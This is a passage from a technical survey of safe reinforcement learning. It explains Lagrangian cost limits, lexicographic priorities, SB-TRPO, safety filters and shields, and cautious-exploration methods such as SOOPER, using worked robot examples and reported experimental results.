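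*Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and the plain Lagrangian version of TRPO, even after considerable tuning. On a task where a car drives to goals, the average cost was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without it. However, the costliest 1% of episodes each cost at least 83 with PID control, compared with at least 64 without it.

In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to make the updates steadier with a control technique that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. In their best cases, they report 74% fewer safety violations and 67% lower average costs. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* traces the instability to the non-convex shape of the combined objective. If this is right, a better controller for the multiplier can remove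 only part of the oscillation.

Spoor and colleagues question whether these methods should aim to minimise violations during training. A Lagrangian method only approaches the limit over time, so they suggest saving policies throughout training and deploying the best one that complies, rather than simply the last one. However, this does not help an agent that has to learn on a real robot.

### When the limit is too tight

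A cost limit of zero is difficult for Lagrangian methods. Because cost cannot be negative, the agent can never get below the limit, so the multiplier λ can only rise or stay where it is. This does no harm to the two-route robot as long as the slow route is perfectly safe. Once λ rises past 15, the robot switches to the slow route, the violations end, and λ stops changing.

Suppose, however, that the slow route has violations in 1% of runs, and that the robot can also stay parked for 0 points. The slow route then scores 7 − 0.01λ, and with a step size of 10, λ rises by 0.1 every round. After roughly 6,800 more rounds, λ passes 700, the slow route's score becomes negative, and the robot stops driving. The violation rate did not change during those rounds, and the designer may have been satisfied with it. A grid agent whose cost includes unavoidable energy losses would face the same growing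 penalty, but it has no harmless way to stop working.

Wagner and colleagues saw failures of this kind when they ran ten existing methods with a limit of zero on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. On a goal task with many hazards, the Lagrangian version of TRPO had no violations in 79% of episodes but earned a return of only 0.11. CPO had no violations in 86% of episodes but earned −1.5, so it ended up about as far from its goals as it began, or further. In *GUARD*, CPO-type methods did almost the reverse, keeping their reward and sacrificing safety, so neither pattern is a fixed property of the method.

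Loosening the limit is not always a good remedy. When Wagner and colleagues raised it from zero to 15, the existing methods used the extra allowance on the speed-limit tasks and the car's circle task, and became much less safe for little additional reward. On harder tasks, rewards rose modestly and safety clearly declined. Wagner and colleagues argue that a positive limit makes sense for wear or battery use, but not where any violation is a catastrophe. In that case, a limit of 15 helps the algorithm learn but allows violations the designer would not accept.

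### Strict priorities

In another approach, the agent first finds out how safe it can be, then looks for the highest return among policies that are equally safe, so the designer does not need to know what level of safety is achievable. Researchers call this order of priorities lexicographic, after the way a dictionary compares the second letters of two words only if their first letters are the same.

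Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give a definition that also allows policies that are merely good enough. Let J₁ be the safety score, for example the negative of expected cost, and J₂ the return. For a tolerance ε of zero or more, the permitted policies are those with

(highest achievable J₁) − J₁(π) ≤ ε

and the agent chooses the one with the highest J₂. If there are more objectives, the same rule applies to each in turn, always among the policies that remain.

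For the two-route robot, the lowest achievable violation rate is zero. With zero tolerance, only the slow route qualifies, so the robot earns 7 points. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the robot may have violations in up to 10% of runs, and the coin toss is best, with 8.5 points. A cost limit of 10% gives the same result, but only because the slow route is perfectly safe.

Suppose ice on the floor raises the violation rate to 12% on the slow route and 32% on the fast one. A cost limit of 10% now has no solution, and a Lagrange multiplier would rise indefinitely. A robot with strict priorities and zero tolerance takes the slow route. With a tolerance of 10 points, it may have violations in up to 22% of runs, so it chooses between the routes by coin toss, as before. The permitted violation rate therefore depends on the lowest rate the robot can achieve. This is useful in an unfamiliar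 environment, but the designer no longer controls the absolute level of risk.

### How an agent learns priorities

Skalse and colleagues developed two families of algorithms. For each objective, one family learns a separate estimate of how much each action will eventually yield. In each state, it discards the actions whose safety estimate is more than a tolerance τ below the best, then picks the remaining action with the highest estimated return.

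This applies the tolerance to single actions rather than to whole policies. For the two-route robot, the fast route is 20 percentage points less safe than the slow one. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points per action, the robot discards the fast route and earns 7 points, even though the coin toss would keep its overall violation rate within 10%. With a tolerance of just over 20 percentage points, both routes qualify and the robot always takes the fast one, so no per-action tolerance leads it to toss the coin.

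Small tolerances can also add up, because the agent may use the full tolerance at every step. Skalse and colleagues prove that, once the agent has learned, its total loss on the safety score is at most τ/(1 − γ), where τ is the tolerance for one action and γ is the discount factor. This limit is 100τ with a discount factor of 0.99 and 200τ with the 0.995 used for the grid.

Their other family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly and uses Lagrange multipliers. It improves the safety score until the score stops rising, records that level, and then raises the return while constraining safety to stay close to it. In effect, the algorithm sets its own cost limit by measurement. It updates all the objectives at once but at different speeds, which is faster than finishing one before starting the next.

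Neither family protects the agent during training. The proof that the action-based algorithm reaches the right policy assumes the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, including the unsafe ones.

### Results and a doubtful success

Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three methods for constrained problems, running each ten times on three tasks. In the first task, an agent balances a pole on a cart. It earns more reward the higher it holds the pole, but incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. Most methods learned to be quite safe. Among those, the action-based priority method earned the most reward, roughly as much as agents with no safety preference. The two policy-based priority methods reduced cost further but earned less reward.

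The results were different in a large grid, where the agent has to reach a goal quickly without entering unsafe squares and a random push moves it off course 10% of the time. The action-based method was the safest of all but earned no reward. The two policy-based methods were about as safe as the best of the constrained methods and earned more reward than any of them. The amount of reward lost to strict priority therefore depended on the learning algorithm as well as the task.

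In the third task, a car had to cross a busy junction. Every method had about as many collisions as an agent that acts at random, but most still learned to reach their destination more often. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, because an agent that can't improve its first objective turns to its second. "Gracefully" is hard to accept for a real car, since its owner would probably prefer that it did not drive if it had not learned to avoid collisions. A cost limit would at least have shown that the requirement was not met.

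### Any safety gain outweighs any loss

An obvious objection to strict priority is that it ignores how much reward is lost for a tiny gain in safety. Suppose the slow route has violations in one run per million and earns 7 points, while crawling would reduce this to 0.9 per million but earn only 0.1 points. With zero tolerance, the robot has to crawl. If it is allowed to stay parked and a parked robot never commits a violation, it has to park. Few people make decisions this way, even about serious risks.

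A strict priority also requires more precision than learned estimates can provide. A neural network rarely predicts exactly the same cost for two equally safe actions, so with zero tolerance, the agent would choose between them based on estimation errors and never consider the task.

A tolerance solves both problems. If the designer treats differences of less than one violation per thousand runs as unimportant, the robot takes the slow route and earns its 7 points. Spoor and colleagues cite a related argument from the original Safety Gym study, that once a system meets its safety requirement, further improvement doesn't make it safer in any relevant sense. But the tolerance is another number that someone has to choose, and an action just outside it is forbidden however much it would earn, while one just inside it counts as perfectly safe.

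### Good-enough actions on a robot

*Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) extends strict priorities to robots with continuous actions, such as speeds and joint movements. Its method, PSQD, first trains the agent on the safety task alone. This gives each state an "action indifference space", the set of actions that are close enough to the safest one. The agent then learns its main task using only actions from this set. During the safety training, PSQD also rewards the agent for varied behaviour, so that it finds as many good-enough actions as possible and has more to choose from when learning the main task.

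Rietz and colleagues tested PSQD on a flat area with a goal at the top and an obstacle shaped like an upside-down U. They first combined two separately learned skills, avoiding the obstacle and heading for the goal, without further training. The agent never hit the obstacle, but when it started inside the U, it sometimes got stuck near the closed end. Its safety preference blocked the direct path, and its estimates for the main task did not account for this. After further training on only previously recorded data, the agent learned to drive out of the U and around it. It then performed about as well as a conventional path planner.

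PSQD was also the only method in the comparison that kept its collisions at zero while it learned the main task. It earned less task reward than some of the others because it had to detour around the obstacle, while those agents drove through it to save time. Results were similar on a simulated robot arm, where PSQD moved around a forbidden region that a competing agent passed through.

The record of zero collisions excludes any that occurred while the agent was learning to avoid the obstacle. Rietz and colleagues acknowledge that the tolerance is hard to set because its scale depends on the rewards and the network's estimates. They suggest that designers look at a few important states and choose a value that rules out the actions they consider unacceptable.

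### SB-TRPO

Wagner and colleagues designed SB-TRPO for preferences that allow no violations. Like CPO, it keeps each update within a trust region around the current policy, but it has no separate recovery phase. Each update only has to achieve a fixed share β of the largest cost reduction available in that region, and can use the rest of the permitted change to improve reward. They call β the safety bias and set it to 0.75 in their main experiments.

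The practical version calculates two steps, one that raises reward as fast as possible and one that lowers cost as fast as possible. It then mixes them:

step = (1 − μ) × reward step + μ × cost step

The algorithm chooses the smallest μ that achieves the required cost reduction. Suppose the cost step would lower the cost by 2 units and the reward step would raise it by 1. With β = 0.75, the update must lower the cost by 1.5, so (1 − μ) × 1 − μ × 2 = −1.5, which gives μ = 5/6. If the reward step alone would lower the cost by at least 1.5, μ is zero and the update uses only the reward step. Before applying the update, the algorithm shrinks it if necessary to stay in the trust region and keep the estimated cost from rising.

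With β = 1, the ideal version of the rule behaves much like CPO. Wagner and colleagues prove that with β below 1, in problems with finitely many states and actions, it converges to the lowest achievable cost and the highest return among policies with that cost. Strict priority with zero tolerance would give the same solution. The proof assumes exact knowledge of return and cost, which the practical version has to estimate from samples.

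They trained SB-TRPO and ten existing methods for 20 million steps on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five repetitions each. The table compares SB-TRPO with the Lagrangian version of TRPO, CPO, and CUP, a method that pulls each updated policy back towards the permitted set. Each cell gives the average return, then the share of episodes without a violation. The existing methods had a cost limit of zero, while SB-TRPO does not need a cost limit.

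| Task | SB-TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, circle | 7.5 / 99% | 13 / 81% | 1.0 / 99% | 9.6 / 75% |
| Point robot, push | 0.43 / 79% | −0.65 / 78% | −1.6 / 77% | 0.18 / 67% |
| Car, push | 0.53 / 71% | −0.21 / 89% | −1.4 / 93% | −0.03 / 47% |
| Point robot, goal | 2.4 / 68% | 0.11 / 79% | −1.5 / 86% | 7.2 / 15% |
| Car, goal | 2.1 / 66% | 0.29 / 75% | −0.89 / 82% | 6.1 / 15% |
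| Hopper, speed limit | 860 / 100% | 160 / 60% | 880 / 100% | 1,400 / 72% |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 49 / 98% | 21 / 33% | −3.8 / 99% | 38 / 90% |

On the two goal tasks, SB-TRPO earned the highest return of any method that avoided violations in at least half its episodes. It was less safe than CPO on these tasks but learned to do them, while CPO's return was negative. CPO seems to have spent much of its training in recovery, which may explain the difference. On the car's circle task, its updates were mostly around 90 degrees or more from the direction of increasing reward, while most of SB-TRPO's were at 60 to 70 degrees. CPO did not have this difficulty on the hopper, where it was as safe as SB-TRPO and earned slightly more.

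Varying β between 0.6 and 0.9 in SB-TRPO produced a nearly linear trade-off between reward and safety, so designers still have to choose a balance. In theory, every β below 1 leads to the same final policy, but in a finite training run with noisy estimates, a lower β yields more reward and more violations.

On the harder tasks, every method also fell far short of the zero-violation target. SB-TRPO violated its preference in about a third of the goal episodes, with an average cost of 18. Wagner and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to rare cost signals and noise in the estimates. They assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting where violations do no harm, and they recommend adding safeguards when the finished policy operates outside that setting.

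## Filters that block unsafe actions

A safety filter checks each action that the policy proposes before the machine carries it out, and changes any action it cannot verify as safe. Penalties, cost limits and priorities change the policy itself, so a policy trained with them can still do harm before training is finished. Engineers can add a filter to almost any policy, during training, after it, or both.

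### From proposal to action

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall at 2 metres per second, and its brakes can take off 2 metres per second every second. It needs 1 metre to stop. Ten times a second, the robot and its filter go through these steps:

1. The policy proposes an action, such as continuing at full speed.
2. The filter uses a model of the robot to predict where that action would lead.
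3. If the robot could still stop in time afterwards, the filter passes the action on unchanged.
4. If not, the filter substitutes a safe action, such as braking.

When the robot is 1.1 metres from the wall, another tenth of a second at full speed would bring it to 0.9 metres, too close to avoid hitting it. A filter therefore has to keep the robot within a set of states where it can remain indefinitely without a violation. Control engineers call this a controlled-invariant set.

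*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways to block unsafe actions. Action masking removes the unsafe options before the policy chooses. If a policy would turn left with 50% probability, go straight with 30% and turn right with 20%, and turning right is unsafe, masking raises the probabilities of turning left and going straight to 62.5% and 37.5%. Action replacement swaps an unsafe choice for a random safe action or the output of a simple backup controller. Action projection swaps it for the closest safe action, so a command of 3 metres per second becomes 1.6 if that is the fastest safe speed.

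Masking requires the filter to compute a large part of the safe set at every step, whereas replacement can work with a single safe action. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which is available for speeds but may not be for a set of discrete options. Krasowski and colleagues compared all three methods on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated drone. Every method prevented violations, and replacement, though comparatively simple to build, performed best on average across five learning algorithms.

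### Shields, barriers and predictions

The word "shield" often refers to a safety filter built from a logical rule, though many researchers use it for any safety filter. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, such as "never enter the loading bay before the truck has stopped". Software converts the rule into a diagram of states and transitions and checks which actions can never lead to a breach. In an early example by Alshiekh and colleagues (2018), the agent ranks several actions and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. However, building the diagram takes exponentially more work as the number of states grows, so the method suits only small problems with separate, countable states.

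For continuous motion, engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a function h(s) of the state that is positive inside a safe region and zero at its edge. The filter permits only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −κ × h(s)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and κ is a positive constant. Suppose the robot sets its speed directly and h is its distance from a safety margin around the wall. When the robot drives straight at the wall, h shrinks at the robot's speed, so the condition becomes speed ≤ κ × h. With κ = 1 per second, the robot may approach at 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres from the margin, but only at 0.5 metres per second when it is half a metre away. It slows down smoothly and never crosses the margin.

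For many machines, a computer can find the nearest action that satisfies this condition very quickly. Finding a suitable h is hard, especially among moving obstacles. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, add that a machine may be unable to carry out the actions a barrier function requires. In the example, a robot that follows the speed limit from 2 metres away must at first slow down by 2 metres per second every second, which a robot with weaker brakes could not do.

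At every step, a predictive filter searches for a plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. The plan must stay within every limit and end in a state known to be safe, such as standing still. The machine carries out only the first action before the filter plans again. If the filter then finds no valid plan, the machine continues with the previous one. The filter that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used on a simulated drone planned 20 steps ahead, or 0.4 seconds. Such filters need less preparation than barrier functions but more computation while the machine runs.

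### What a false alarm costs

The fast route in the two-route example leads to a violation in 20% of runs. Suppose every fast run earns 10 points, and a filter diverts only the runs that would end in a violation to a path that earns 6. The robot earns 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 points on average, without any violations. The coin toss earned 8.5 and had violations in 10% of runs. The filter does better because it responds to warning signs during the run, while the coin toss fixes the route in advance. A policy that could observe the same signs might learn to leave the fast route without a filter.

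If the filter also diverts half of the harmless runs, only 40% of runs stay on the fast route and the average return drops to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.6. If it diverts more than about 69% of the harmless runs, the robot would earn more on the slow route. Missing dangerous runs raises the return. If the filter has no false alarms but misses a quarter of the dangerous runs, the average return is 9.4, but 5% of runs end in a violation. The loss of reward therefore depends on the filter's accuracy, and a higher return can mean that the filter is missing more dangerous runs.

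Krasowski and colleagues explain that verification usually overestimates the range of states an action could lead to. A sound filter therefore never passes an unsafe action but may block safe ones. In *Predictive Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on robots, Elnagdi (2026) found that shields with fixed settings often made agents so cautious that they learned poorly. To address this, he uses a second agent that adjusts the shield's settings to the surroundings while the robot moves.

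### When filtering costs nothing

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a "perfect" filter does not lower the best achievable safe return. A perfect filter always outputs a safe action and leaves every safe proposal unchanged. An action counts as safe only if all its possible outcomes stay within the largest controlled-invariant set that contains no failures.

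The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. Whatever the agent proposes, the machine carries out a safe action, and the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it. So in every state s,

max over all a of Q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe a of Q(s, a)

where φ(s, a) is the filter's output and Q is the expected return of an action followed by the best safe behaviour. The best policy with the filter therefore earns exactly as much as the best policy that never commits a violation.

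The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and that every episode starts in a state from which the agent can stay safe. Rewards must be bounded, and the environment, reward and filter must not change over time. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter if it still explores enough. The theorem doesn't establish how long convergence takes.

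The theorem compares the filtered policy with the best policy that obeys the rule, so it shows only that the filter adds no loss beyond what the preference itself causes. With a perfect filter, the speed-limited runner would still be limited to 300 points instead of 500. Like a strict priority with zero tolerance, a perfect filter would also keep the robot parked if every route carried even a tiny risk.

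Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect filters with a simulated car from Safety-Gymnasium. The car had to reach a goal among pillars or drive around a circle inside a walled square. Both filters used a fallback policy trained to keep the car safe. One filter relied on a learned estimate of how safe the car was. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could stop. The simulating filter had no violations in five training runs on each task. The filter with the learned estimate had some, though fewer than CPO or an agent without a filter.

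Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the final return of the unfiltered one. On the circle task, the agent with the simulating filter achieved a significantly higher return than the unfiltered agent and learned faster. A filter cannot raise the highest possible return, so the unfiltered agent had evidently not found the best policy. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped by keeping the car away from the wall, so that more of its experience was useful. On the goal task, the car could often take a short path that needed no intervention, and the filter sped up learning less.

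The count of zero violations covers 100,000 training steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task, but not the two million steps that the fallback policy needed beforehand. Learning a filter this way therefore still requires dangerous practice, but in a simulator.

### Unsafe proposals that look alike

Even a filter that leaves the best achievable return unchanged can make that return harder to reach. If the fastest safe speed is 1.6 metres per second, projection changes proposals of 1.7 and 3 to 1.6. Both earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn from it that 1.7 was closer to the safe limit. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

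The effect of aliasing, in which the filter turns several proposed actions into the same executed action, depends on where the designer places the filter. If the filter is part of the environment, the agent has to learn from experience that these proposals lead to the same result. If it is part of the policy, the training algorithm calculates how a small change in the proposal would change the executed action. In some directions the executed action would not change, so learning in those directions stops. Markgraf and colleagues prove that under mild assumptions both designs have the same best achievable return. In their experiments, aliasing did more damage when the filter was part of the policy, but with suitable corrections this design could match or outperform placing the filter in the environment.

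A common correction is to penalise the agent for the size of the filter's intervention:

training reward = task reward − α × (proposed action − executed action)²

With α = 1, a proposal of 1.7 loses 0.01 points and a proposal of 3 loses 1.96, so the reward again reflects which was closer. The learning algorithm matters too. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) found that projection generally disrupts Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, but that a simple alternative solves the problem.

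### Filtering during training or afterwards

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared simulated drones trained with a predictive filter to drones that received the filter only after training. Each drone had to follow a figure-eight path for five seconds and could earn at most 250 points. The path reached slightly beyond the permitted area, so a drone could not follow it perfectly without leaving that area. The drones trained with the filter were also penalized for corrections and started each episode in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan.

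| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, best penalty for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

Adding a filter after training lowered the return of the agent in the first row by 22 points. The agent had not learned to account for the filter, so it kept proposing actions that the filter then corrected, and the drone flew jerkily, which engineers call chattering. Training with the filter recovered 14 of those points, but returns varied by about 14 to 17 points within each group, and a simple penalty for violations recovered 10. The filter had a much larger effect on violations during training, which it almost eliminated.

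The results on a real drone were similar. Agents trained in simulation with the filter earned 316.1 of 375 points, 20% more than agents trained with neither the filter nor a penalty for violations (263.5). However, agents trained with only the penalty earned 311.7, so most of the improvement seems to come from having some safety signal during training, not from the filter specifically.

In simulation, the filtered agents needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a return of 200, but each step took about five times as long to compute, so they were probably slower overall. The trade-off would be better on a real machine, where carrying out the steps takes most of the time.

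Some agents also came to depend on the filter. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed it, the return of the agent with a correction weight of 1 fell from 214.1 to 31.2. The agent with a weight of 10 kept its average return, since the larger penalty for corrections gave it a stronger incentive to propose safe actions itself. But every agent committed violations without the filter, so a larger penalty does not make the filter safe to remove.

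### Guardian

An agent can also misjudge its prospects if its value estimates include actions that the filter would block. Suppose a state offers a blocked shortcut that seems worth 10 points and a safe action worth 6. An agent that values the state at 10 will keep returning to it, only for the filter to divert it each time. In October 2025, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, proposed a method that addresses this. A learner pursues reward without any safety term, while a component called the Guardian projects each action onto the safe set. The Guardian also restricts the learner's estimates to safe actions:

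value of an action = reward + γ × (value of the best safe action in the next state)

Cai and colleagues prove that repeated updates of this kind converge to a single solution if every state has at least one safe action. The designer has to supply the rule that determines which actions are safe.

The method was tested on 26 Atari video games, with 100,000 steps of play per game plus recorded games by other agents. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, it averaged 3.02, compared with 2.69 for the best competitor and 2.07 for RLPD, the method it builds on. The median scores were much closer, at 1.25 for the new method and 1.23 for the best competitor, so a minority of games accounts for much of the lead.

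Removing the Guardian lowered the score in all six games tested, for example from 286 to 172 in *Amidar*. Keeping the projection but removing the restriction on value estimates lowered the scores in *Breakout* and *Qbert* even more than removing the entire Guardian did. This supports the idea that a filter works best if the agent's estimates take it into account.

The evidence on safety is weaker. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the method's median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the next-best method, a shield that uses a learned classifier. But a filter that guarantees safe actions should have no violations, so the violations must have included events that the rule did not cover, or the policy must have run without its filter. The method's *Seaquest* score also differs between experiments, from 7,245 points in the main comparison to 3,062 in a comparison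 of safety mechanisms.

Atari games are also a favourable setting because losing a life usually lowers the score. Safety and performance therefore mostly align, as they do for a robot that loses time in every collision. The results provide little evidence about a runner that earns reward by speeding. A later version of the paper, *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL* (Cai, Zhang and Wang, 2026), presents the same method under a new title.

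### Wrong models and missing exits

A filter can let a dangerous action through if its model is wrong. Suppose the floor is wet and the brakes slow the robot by only 1 metre per second each second. From 2 metres per second, it now needs 2 metres to stop, so a filter that allows for 1 metre will let it hit the wall. The designer could always assume a wet floor, but on dry days the filter would then brake when the robot still had plenty of room, and these false alarms would reduce return.

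Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues faced this choice with their real drone. The largest error in the model's predictions was 0.1267, compared with 0.0205 in simulation. Because there were many outliers, they designed the filter for errors up to 0.0515, the average error plus three standard deviations. This made the filter less restrictive, but its guarantee no longer covered the largest errors they measured.

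Sometimes the filter has no safe action to choose. A person may step in front of a robot that is too close to stop, or an episode may begin with the robot already moving too fast. Designers can prevent unsafe starts by testing each starting state first, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did. They also softened the drone's limits so that the filter always had a solution, which is why 0.22% of training steps still violated those limits.

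Safety is harder to guarantee around other people and vehicles. Krasowski and colleagues note that designers often weaken the safety requirement so that unavoidable violations caused by others don't count. When obstacles move, a state that was safe to stop in may not remain safe, and Krasowski and colleagues knew of no straightforward way for a predictive filter to keep its guarantee in that case. A power grid has no equivalent of braking to a halt, so a safe fallback is harder to define for its runtime shields.

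The model can be much simpler than the real system, but it must allow for everything the system might do that affects safety. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that without such a model, no method can guarantee safety during training, and the agent has to learn what is dangerous from experience.

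## Exploring cautiously while learning

An agent that learns on a real machine has to avoid safety violations before it knows what causes them. Designers therefore start the agent with behaviour they already know to be safe, and let it depart from that behaviour only as far as its data justify. This limits violations during training, but it can keep the agent from finding better policies, because some safe actions look dangerous until they are tried.

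### Widening the safe set

Most methods of this kind repeat four steps:

1. The agent begins with at least one safe policy.
2. It fits a model of the dynamics, meaning the way each action changes the state, and estimates how wrong each prediction could be.
3. It looks for a policy that stays within the cost limit under every version of the dynamics that fits the data so far, and carries that policy out.
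4. It adds the new data to the model. This rules out some versions of the dynamics, so more policies pass the test in step 3.

The policies that pass form the safe set, and researchers call its growth safe-set expansion. Gaussian processes and ensembles are common models in step 2. A Gaussian process is a statistical method whose error margins widen with distance from the data. An ensemble is a group of neural networks trained on the same data, and the agent measures uncertainty by how much their predictions differ.

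The agent has to avoid uncertain situations to stay safe, but it also has to visit some of them to learn. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) handles this by planning optimistically about the unknown dynamics and pessimistically about the safety constraints. Its agent seeks out informative situations, but only those it can reach safely even if its model is wrong in the worst plausible way.

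### A safe shortcut that stays untried

Suppose a robot crosses a building on carpet and earns 7 points per trip. A shortcut over tiles would earn 10, but the robot would have to brake from 2 metres per second to a stop within 1.5 metres to avoid a wall. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is how quickly its brakes slow it down. On the tiles, a is actually 2 metres per second every second, so the robot would stop in 1 metre, but the robot's estimate only places a between 1 and 3. If a were 1, the robot would need 2 metres and hit the wall, so step 3 forbids the shortcut.

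More trips on the carpet improve the robot's estimate for carpet but not for tiles. After a thousand trips, the plausible range for tiles is still 1 to 3. A robot that always chooses the permitted route with the highest expected return therefore never learns that the shortcut is safe.

To find out, the robot has to give up some reward for information. At 1 metre per second, it needs at most half a metre to stop, even on the worst plausible tiles, so it can test its brakes on them at that speed. Suppose this trip earns only 5 points but narrows the range to between 1.6 and 2.4. In the worst case, the robot now needs 1.25 metres to stop from full speed, so it may take the shortcut. It earned 2 points less than usual on the test trip, but will earn 3 points more than before on every later trip.

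Now suppose a ramp leads to the tiles, and the robot can climb it only at 2 metres per second. The robot can no longer test its brakes on the tiles at low speed, so it would have to take the shortcut to find out whether it is safe. It stays on the carpet permanently unless someone gives it outside information, such as measurements of the tiles.

### Early methods with a policy in reserve

Several earlier methods pair a policy that pursues reward with another that keeps the agent safe. In *AlwaysSafe*, Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021) observe that not every detail of a state matters for safety, so they group states in a way that preserves the expected cost. They point out that a policy using only these groups is safe but may earn less than the maximum reward, while a policy using the full state can be optimal but has no safety guarantee. Their agent shifts from the conservative policy to a reward-seeking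 one during training without breaking the constraint. It operated safely even when reward and safety conflicted, and performed better when they were aligned.

Recovery RL, which Thananjeyan and colleagues introduced in 2021, likewise separates a task policy from a recovery policy that takes over when a violation looks likely. Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, blend the two outputs instead of switching between them:

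executed action = m × policy's action + (1 − m) × instinct's action

The "instinct" is a second network that takes the state and the proposed action as input and outputs its own action and m, a number between 0 and 1. Grbic and Risi trained it on a navigation task where collisions were acceptable, then froze it and used it to protect an untrained policy on two new tasks.

On a button-pressing task, the agent protected by the instinct had a median of 608 collisions over all of training, or roughly one per hundred episodes. This count excludes collisions during the instinct's own training. Agents without the instinct had far more collisions, including one that had already trained on the original task. The protected agent moved more carefully and earned slightly less task reward.

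### SOOPER: starting from a conservative policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) describes a method, SOOPER, that also keeps a safe policy in reserve, but uses it to guide learning as well as to prevent violations. SOOPER starts with a "prior policy" that is safe but performs modestly. This policy can come from a simulator or recorded data.

Before the agent takes a proposed action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the remaining cost, assuming the prior policy takes over after that action. The forecast includes a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. If the total is below the cost limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the prior policy acts.

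Suppose the limit is 25 and the agent has accumulated a cost of 10, with no discounting. If a proposed action is forecast to add 12, the total is 22 and the agent may proceed. If a riskier action is forecast to add 18, the total is 28 and the prior policy takes control. SOOPER resembles a safety filter with a fallback policy, but it improves its model as the agent learns, so the prior policy takes over less often.

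Between episodes, the agent practises inside its learned model, where unsafe attempts do no harm. A practice run ends whenever SOOPER would have switched to the prior policy, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from that point. If that estimate is 7 points, the agent gains by avoiding the switch only if it can safely earn more than 7. This turns the problem into an ordinary one with a single reward, so SOOPER needs no Lagrange multiplier. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, the agent had no signal that the prior policy had intervened, and its costs stayed high on two tasks.

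SOOPER also gives the agent a bonus for visiting situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. In the tile example, the slow brake test earns 2 points less than an ordinary trip, so the robot will try the test if the bonus on the tile is more than 2 points larger than on the carpet. ActSafe instead ignores reward while it explores, before it starts on the task. Wendl and colleagues object that such an agent can perform arbitrarily badly while it explores.

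### SOOPER's guarantee and tests

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. They also bound the cumulative regret, which is the total return the agent loses during training compared with the best safe policy. Over N episodes, the regret is at most proportional to

Γ^(7/2) × √N

where Γ measures how much the agent can learn about the dynamics from its data. If Γ stayed constant, a hundred times as many episodes would allow only ten times as much regret, so the average loss per episode would fall to a tenth. In practice Γ grows with the data, so the improvement is slower.

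The proof assumes smooth dynamics, random noise of a standard form and error margins that contain the true dynamics. It also requires a prior policy that is safe under every initially plausible model and that, from any state, is at least as safe as the best safe policy. This last condition is demanding. If a robot is moving fast over tiles, for example, its prior policy must be as safe from that point on as the best safe policy, even if the prior policy has only driven on carpet.

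In simulation, Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies on deliberately inaccurate versions of five tasks, then continued training on the correct versions. They compared SOOPER with two standard constrained methods and with SAILR, which also intervenes when an action looks too risky (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*). All methods started from the same prior policy. SOOPER was the only one to stay within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it matched or outperformed every other method that met the limit. The reported costs are averages over 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit.

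SOOPER also outperformed the other methods when its prior policy came from two million recorded steps of a navigation task. It stayed within the limit on a pole-balancing task with camera images as input and in tests where random disturbances changed the agent's actions.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, and its cost depended on how hard it hit them and whether it left the arena. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward and kept the average cost within the limit throughout training, over five repetitions. In a second test, the starting policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving, and SOOPER again improved on it within the limit. Both tests show that the method can work on a real machine, but they compare it only with its starting policy,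 so a different method might have achieved the same improvement.

### SBSRL: testing a policy on sampled dynamics

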